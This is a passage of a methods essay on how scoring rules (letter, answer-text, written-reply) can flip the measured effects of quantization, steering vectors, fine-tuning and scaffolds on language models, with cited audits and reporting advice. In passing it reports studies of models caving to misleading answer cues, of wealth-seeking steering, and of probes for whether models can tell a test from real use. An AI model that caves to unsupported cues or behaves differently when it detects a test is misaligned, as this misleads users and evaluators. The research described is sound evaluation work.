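The experiment was more complicated than this example because the researchers used letter probabilities, averaged over the option orders, to decide which answer started ahead, but measured the effect of steering by scoring the answers' text. Where the two rules give different leading answers, steering towards the one that leads on letter probabilities could change the choice under text scoring.

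Experiments with linear probes support the same account. Probes trained only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example, still picked the correct answer on 78% of ARC Challenge questions for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for mean text scoring. But probability doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. On GSM8K, probes trained on questions where the correct answer was the rarer one still found a correct reply on 70.7% of held-out questions, compared with 78.7% for probes trained on the usual kind. The gap would probably have been much larger if the probes had tracked only probability.

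### Vectors that work backwards

Torop and colleagues describe a reversal that they attribute to the model itself. They look for vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a text with the concept aligns better with the vector than a text without it. For wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, one such vector had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model chose the wealth-seeking option less often as the steering strength rose from negative to positive.

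They searched the attention heads of three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B) for five concepts, and picked three inverted and three regular vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept. They chose the vectors using one set of questions and measured them again on another, so the inversions are unlikely to be due to chance in the selection. Because they searched for the most extreme vectors, the number of examples can't be used to estimate how common such vectors are.

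The multiple-choice scores here are based on answer letters, but a simple preference for one letter would not explain the pattern if the target answer is A as often as B. In that case, pushing the model towards either letter would move its score towards 50%, so large positive and large negative strengths should have similar effects. Instead, the inverted vectors moved the score fairly steadily in one direction across the whole range of strengths. Torop and colleagues also discarded strengths at which the model chose the same option for more than 80% of its answers.

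Their better evidence comes from the model's internal states rather than its answers. They steered one head and measured how the states of later heads changed at the last token of the question, before the model had produced anything. Regular vectors moved the states of the later heads towards those heads' own vectors for the concept, and inverted vectors moved them away. The direction of this change alone was enough to classify 81% of the 90 vectors correctly as regular or inverted.

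They then applied the finding to ITI, which normally steers all its selected heads in the same direction. They reversed the sign of the steering for each head whose response was negative. This improved 27 of 30 results on written replies, as judged by a language model. Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. Ordinary ITI left it at 0.71 when meant to raise it and increased it to 0.75 when meant to lower it. With those heads' signs reversed, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65. The three results that did not improve were all in Qwen, and Torop and colleagues don't explain them. Because they built separate vectors for multiple choice and written replies, the results show that inversion occurs in both settings, but not that any one vector is inverted in both.

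Some of this may be the answer-basin effect again. A chat model usually prefers the option that doesn't seek wealth, so a vector that strengthens existing preferences would suppress wealth-seeking. But Torop and colleagues found regular and inverted vectors for the same model and concept. The model's initial preference can't explain why one head's vector has the intended effect and another's has the opposite effect on the same questions.

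The letter effect and the inverted vectors can both produce a negative number where the experimenter expected a positive one, but for different reasons. Reassigning the letters changes neither the question nor the right answer, so if that alone reverses the measured effect, the original number was an artefact of the labels and can't support a claim about judgement. An inversion that appears in the model's internal states before any answer exists, and also in replies without letters, can't come from the letter scoring. The answer-basin reversal isn't a scoring artefact either, because the answers' probabilities did move as measured, but it is wrong to describe that vector as one for correctness.

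### An effect that kept its direction

Changing the scoring rule often doesn't change the sign of an intervention's measured effect. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied how post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, affects a model's response to misleading cues. A cue, such as "I think the answer is B," points to a wrong option without giving evidence for it. The model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong option with it. Gupta and colleagues read most answers from the probabilities of the option letters.

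The letter reading matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for the assistant models that were checked. For base models on plain text, it matched on only 60% to 93% of the items in the main comparison. In a smaller check, it matched on 56% for Gemma-2-2b, which often began its answer with a new line. The error therefore changes with the intervention, which is the condition under which the measured effect can reverse.

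Gupta and colleagues rescored the comparison using written answers. Every change from base model to assistant kept its direction. The only increase in caving that had been significant, in OLMo-2, shrank from about 10 points (33% to 43%, p = 0.04) to 7 points (p = 0.21) and lost significance. The two results do not conflict much, because the estimates are close and the first p-value was only just below the usual threshold.

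A later stage of training gave a similar result. The measure was how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option it pointed to, which is a target-answer score with a false target. In Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the final reinforcement learning stage increased this rise by 0.047 on 400 items. That letter reading left out tokens that join a bracket to a letter, such as "(B". Including them reduced the increase to 0.036, still clearly above zero.

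The prompt format mattered more than the scoring rule. When Gupta and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of each model in chat format, post-training seemed to increase caving in four of six models. With plain-text prompts, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few chances to cave.

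Even if an intervention has the same effect on letters and written answers to multiple-choice questions, that effect may not extend to questions without options. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues undid 80% of the switches caused by a suggested answer by resetting the activations of seven attention heads. Some of these heads attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option. On free-form questions, resetting the same heads undid only 16% of the switches, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads.

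## What to run and report before calling an effect real

There are good reasons for letter, answer-text and generated-answer scoring, but each fails in a different way. One option is to favor none of them and expect any claim about a model to hold under more than one. If an intervention raises accuracy under rules that fail differently, a single scoring error is unlikely to explain the gain. Agreement still doesn't prove the effect is real, because a wrong answer key, or test questions that leaked into the fine-tuning data, would distort the results under all of them.

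Abbas and colleagues don't go this far. For small models, they recommend measuring the effect with answer-text scoring, reporting it under more than one normalisation, and treating it as established when the normalisations agree in sign and significance. They reject letter scoring, even averaged over all rotations, as a check on text scoring because it measured a different change in their models. By their standard, only one of the ten effects they found under mean scoring is established.

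Which scoring rules an effect should hold under depends partly on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that quantization changed how a model ranks answer texts after a bare prompt, the effect doesn't also have to appear when the model is scored on answer letters. A claim that the model lost knowledge is broader, so the loss should also appear when the model can see the options, provided it can use the letters at all. Different normalisations of a text score use the same prompt and token probabilities, so their agreement doesn't rule out a problem with either. An effect that doesn't hold under a second rule may still be real, but the researcher has to limit the claim to the rule that produced it.

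### Choices to fix before the run

Tsvilodub and colleagues show how much freedom an unreported scoring choice gives a researcher. They scored four models on the same questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language, using five methods: written replies, answer texts, labels, ratings on a five-point scale, and the similarity of embeddings. No method was best for every model. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the best method was written replies, answer texts or labels, depending on the kind of question.

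A researcher who tries several methods and reports the most favourable one can overstate a result without meaning to. Tsvilodub and colleagues openly did some of this when they reported the rating method using whichever scale worked best for each model. They suggest preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. Their evidence comes from one small dataset and models that are now old, and they didn't test an intervention.

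The plan for measuring an effect should name a primary scoring rule, at least one rule of another kind, the items, and what will count as agreement between rules. Without a primary rule, trying several raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent rules at the usual 5% threshold, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Results from real scoring rules are correlated, so the chance would usually be lower.

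The plan also has to describe each rule in more detail than "accuracy on MMLU", so that someone else can run it. The description should include the full prompt with any solved examples and chat template, the scored string, the normalisation and its unit, and the order of the options. For written replies, it should also include the decoding settings, the length limit and the parser.

Small details of a prompt can change the result, so they are worth reporting. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, an experimenter's prompt told the model to reply with only a letter. Moving that instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 19.0 points on 36 shared items and lowered Qwen3-4B's. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, so its position may not explain the whole difference. On all 42 items that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, its score rose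 by 14.3 points, so the item set is worth reporting too.

When the intervention is quantization, batching and the number format of the unmodified model also matter. LLM.int8() can give different answers when the batches change, so Abbas and colleagues advise scoring one item at a time at every precision, or at least keeping the same batches and padding. Google released Gemma-3-1B in bfloat16, but Abbas and colleagues used float16, a different 16-bit format, as their reference. When they switched the reference to bfloat16, the 4-bit effect kept its sign and significance in 12 of 14 comparisons.

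### What to record and report

A letter score from a single option order is weak evidence that an effect is real. Abbas and colleagues measured the effect of quantization with the options in the released order and again in the reversed order. The two effects had the same sign in only 43 of 80 comparisons, and four significant effects reversed. Many of the 80 effects were close to zero, so some of this disagreement is noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the four significant reversals. For evaluators who need letter scoring, Abbas and colleagues recommend averaging over all rotations of the options and reporting how often the model picks the first option, separately for each item set and precision. A combined rate could hide a rise on one item set and a fall on another.

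For written replies, the equivalent figure is the share that the parser can't read, before and after the intervention. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared models on their own with the same models inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times or give it tools. A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but the measurement problem is the same. With the ReAct scaffold, the share of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice replies that the parser couldn't read rose from 1.0% to 3.4%. The scaffold appeared to lower the model's safety score by 1.6 points when the analysis counted unreadable replies as failures, and to raise it by 0.6 points when the analysis left them out. Both effects are small, but reporting only one would have hidden the change of sign.

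Paired results should include the number of items that changed in each direction and an interval for the difference. Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by one point on 1,000 items. If 15 items went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. If the counts were 105 and 95, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.8 points. The measured effect is the same in both cases, but only the first case gives reasonable evidence of a gain.

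Abbas and colleagues also recommend saving the raw score of every option. They stored each answer's summed log-probability, its number of tokens, its log-probability after the neutral prompt, and the letter scores in both orders. Anyone can compute the mean, summed and PMI results from these data without running the model again, which isn't possible if only the chosen options are saved. For generated answers, the equivalent is to save the complete reply so that other researchers can run a different parser on it.

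Finally, someone should read a sample of the replies next to their scores. In the safety part of the quantization study, the original keyword detector found only 33.3% of the refusals that human annotators identified. Abbas and colleagues had already discovered two causes by reading outputs. One model family wrote words such as "can't" with a curly apostrophe missing from the keyword list, and some refusals began after the 200 characters that the detector searched. A corrected detector found 80.0%. These percentages don't describe replies in general, because the sample deliberately included examples of both failures.

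A random sample may contain few of the replies that contribute to a measured effect. Abbas and colleagues suggest labelling the replies whose outcome changed, at both precisions, to test whether the detector's error changed with quantization. Doing the same for a multiple-choice parser would show whether the model changed its answer or only how it wrote it.

### Wording the result

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model and tests it on 1,000 four-option questions. The primary rule is mean answer-text scoring with a bare prompt. The second is letter scoring, which here picks the option with the highest average probability across all four rotations. This invented table gives one result for the primary rule and three possible results for the second.

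| Rule | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Measured effect in points (95% interval) | Share of "A" answers over all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text (primary) | 90 | 40 | +5.0 (2.8 to 7.2) | not applicable |
| Letter, same sign | 80 | 50 | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | 27% to 28% |
| Letter, near zero | 62 | 58 | +0.4 (−1.7 to 2.5) | 27% to 29% |
| Letter, opposite sign | 45 | 85 | −4.0 (−6.2 to −1.8) | 27% to 46% |

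If the signs agree, the researcher could write, "Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.0 points under answer-text scoring and by 3.0 points under letter scoring with balanced option orders," and add that the gain doesn't depend on which of these two rules is used. The report should give both sizes, because there is no reason to treat either one, or their average, as the true size. If item changes under the two rules are unrelated, the interval for the 2.0-point difference between the effects is about −1.1 to 5.1, so the effect may be the same size under both rules.

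If the letter effect is near zero, the researcher can write, "Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5.0 points under answer-text scoring. Letter scoring showed no clear change, with an interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 2.5." Claiming that fine-tuning had no effect on letter accuracy would require an equivalence test, in which the researcher sets a margin for negligible effects beforehand and then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside it. Here the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to 2.2 points, which fits inside a margin of three points but not one of two.

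Gringras set a margin of two points for negligible effects before collecting the data. The ReAct scaffold lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −1.19 to −0.30. This effect is both statistically significant and negligible under that margin, and a report can state both findings without contradiction.

If the two scoring rules give effects with opposite signs, the report should state the disagreement first: "The measured effect of fine-tuning depended on the scoring rule. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points under answer-text scoring and fell by 4.0 points under letter scoring." Averaging the two into a gain of half a point would describe neither result. The researcher also can't conclude that fine-tuning increased the model's knowledge, even though the primary rule showed a gain, because choosing a rule in advance only prevents picking it for its result and doesn't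 make it correct.

The last column shows that the share of "A" answers rose from 27% to 46%, so the model's letter preference probably grew, and averaging over rotations may not have removed all its effects. Listing the options in the prompt and then scoring the answer texts, as Luo and colleagues did, would help narrow down the cause. The researcher should also check whether the gain in the text score comes mainly from items whose correct answer is long. Until one of these checks explains the reversal, the researcher can only make claims about how the two scores changed.

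### Three objections

Scoring small open-weight models under several rules takes little compute. Abbas and colleagues ran eight models at three precisions under all their scoring rules, and tested for batch effects, in roughly a day on a laptop graphics card with 6 GB of memory. For most of the extra rules, they only had to do new arithmetic on saved scores.

The objection is stronger for long written replies from large models. An evaluator can apply the second rule to a random subset of items, but this can only check large effects. In the invented table, about 13% of items change outcome and the interval extends 2.2 points either side of the estimate. With 250 items instead of 1,000, the interval would extend about 4.5 points either side, too far to confirm a gain of three points.

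Using more scoring rules gives a researcher more chances to find a favourable result only if the researcher may pick any one of them. Requiring the rules to agree reduces those chances. If a claim needs a significant result with the same sign under two rules, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can't exceed 5% and will usually be lower. However, requiring agreement also leaves more real effects unconfirmed. If each rule has an 80% chance of detecting an effect and their errors are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. This is a good reason to describe an unconfirmed effect as specific to one rule instead of calling it false.

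The most serious objection to counting how many scoring rules agree is that some rules are plainly invalid for a particular model and shouldn't be counted. If a small model answers at chance when scored by letter, its letter score can't confirm or refute a loss that appears under text scoring. Counting that score anyway could override the result from a valid rule.

Before looking at the measured effect, researchers should set criteria for accepting a scoring rule. Under that rule, the unmodified model should score clearly above chance on the item set, and not because it gives the same answer nearly every time. Its score should also leave room to move in either direction, because a model close to 100% can't show much of a gain. A rule might meet these criteria on one benchmark and fail them on another.

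Researchers should use the unmodified model to judge whether a scoring rule qualifies, because the intervention may be what breaks the rule. In the study by Malik and colleagues, letter scoring worked for the original model, but the ternary version answered "A" almost every time. Dropping the letter score for that reason would discard evidence of damage. Researchers should report that the model lost the ability to answer by letter and use a separate measure to establish whether it also lost knowledge.

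In the reverse case, fine-tuning teaches a model to answer by letter, so letter scoring fails the entry test before training and passes it afterwards. A rise from chance to 60% is then a real gain for anyone who wants answers by letter, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the model had before training.

### Three audits

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, checked their own scoring rule after fine-tuning Qwen3 and Mistral models. They used a program to turn scientific papers into eight kinds of exercise, then studied which kinds helped a model with a kind it hadn't trained on. They measured eight effects. Each effect was the accuracy after training on a selected mixture minus the accuracy after training on equal parts of all seven available kinds.

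They used an embedding model to score written answers by their similarity to a reference answer. An answer counted as correct if either of two numbers exceeded 0.85: the similarity of the whole texts, or the average similarity of their best-matching sentences. If the answer and the reference each have one sentence, the two numbers are identical. With more sentences, the numbers can differ, so an answer that fails on one can pass on the other. Training on the selected mixture can therefore change the score by changing how many sentences the model writes. On critiques of research methods, 94.4% of Mistral's answers had more than one sentence after training on the equal mixture, but only 0.2% did after training on the selected one.

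When Siboni and Rostami used only the sentence average, seven of the eight effects kept their sign and one reversed. The table shows three of the eight effects, including the one that reversed. The last column covers only items that the model answered in one sentence.

| Model and test | Original rule (points) | Sentence average only | One-sentence answers only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, questions that combine two pieces of evidence | +13.76 | +4.79 | +13.22 |
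| Mistral, critiques | +8.56 | larger gain | −0.10 |
| Qwen3, combined-evidence questions from medical abstracts | +3.10 | reversed | −2.96 |

The interval for the gain on medical abstracts excluded zero under the original rule, but Siboni and Rostami don't treat the gain as established. The critique result is harder to judge. It holds under one check and disappears under the other, but fewer than 6% of the answers from one of the two Mistral runs were one sentence long, so the comparison covers an unusual subset.

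A further check averaged the similarity scores directly, without a threshold. All eight effects were then positive, whereas two had been slightly negative under the original rule. No human graded the answers, and every version of the rule used the same embedding model, so none of these checks is really different in kind. The audit was possible because Siboni and Rostami had kept every answer.

Gringras's safety study had much stronger protection against selective reporting. It covered 60,112 scored replies from six models, with a preregistered plan and a public log of departures from it. It also used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices and shows all the results. The plan listed 29 such choices, with about 1,000 to 2,000 combinations expected, but Gringras ran 18 in the primary curve and 384 in an exploratory one. The primary curve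 varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable replies.

The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among several model calls, lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points, and the effect was significant in all 18 combinations. A scaffold that uses a second agent as critic had a much less stable effect. This scaffold lowered the score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory combinations gave a significant improvement.

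Reading the replies was still necessary, even with the curve. In a separate test of ready-made scaffolding software, a faulty search pattern in the parser created a false 48-point gap on factual recall questions. Gringras found the fault by reading replies next to their scores. The primary curve wasn't designed to find such an error, because none of its three choices changes how the parser reads an answer. If the parser records the wrong letter, all 18 combinations contain the mistake.

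Even a result that holds in every combination can be misinterpreted. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options before passing parts of the question on, so many calls to the model no longer contained a multiple-choice question. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open versions of matched questions. Scores on the open versions were 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy test and 9.2 points lower on MMLU. Part of the apparent loss of safety under map-reduce may therefore come from the change of format. Gringras also reports that using a keyword detector instead of a language-model judge to identify refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

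*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports an audit in which changing only the prompt reversed a published kind of result. Researchers had asked whether larger models are better at telling a test from ordinary use. They built a direction, in the same way as a steering vector, from prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest real use. They then scored each model by how well that direction separated new examples of the two kinds. One study reported that the score rises with model size, and another that it falls.

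Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest real use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With the same test announcement, three of the real-use prompts gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. The results of both earlier studies fall within Noël's range.

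Four models are very few for a correlation, but the result isn't only noise. The slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items, and both signs also appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families. A single pair of prompts scored 0.018 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1. Noël estimates that unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541.

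This audit shows that fixing the scoring formula does not always determine the sign of a result. However, it compares models on a score computed from their internal states, so it can't show how often prompts reverse the effect of an intervention on a multiple-choice score. Noël recommends reporting the score for every prompt, the score of a direction with no relevant content, and all the processing choices.

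### Tested practices and untested advice

Researchers have tested some of these practices by checking whether they change a result or expose a fault. Such tests provide weaker evidence than showing that the practices lead to correct conclusions more often.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Balance the option order | Tested on many models; it changes measured effects but doesn't remove every letter preference |
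| Rescore under another rule | Tested; it exposes reversals but doesn't identify the correct sign |
| Read replies or compare them with human labels | Found real faults in the studies by Abbas and colleagues and Gringras; the sample size needed is unclear |
| Use paired tests and intervals | Established statistics, with no special trial needed for language models |
| Vary the prompt | Noël measured its effect on probe scores; its value for measuring interventions is less certain |
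| Save option scores and replies | Advised; it made the rescoring by Abbas and colleagues and by Siboni and Rostami possible |
| Name the full procedure and preregister a primary rule | Advised, mainly by analogy with other sciences |
| Require agreement between rules of different kinds | Advised; Abbas and colleagues disagree when the second rule is letter scoring |

Plausible advice can fail when tested. Based on earlier data, Noël recommended ignoring the first and last layers of a model when looking for the best score. In a preregistered test on new prompts, the restriction's effect on reliability could have been anything from −0.283 to +0.244, and Noël withdrew the recommendation.

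Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of the agreement requirement. The test would need interventions with a known effect, such as training a model on invented facts and testing it on those facts and on others it never saw. Researchers could then compare how often a single preregistered rule gives the correct sign with how often two rules give the correct sign when they agree, and count how many real effects the agreement requirement misses.
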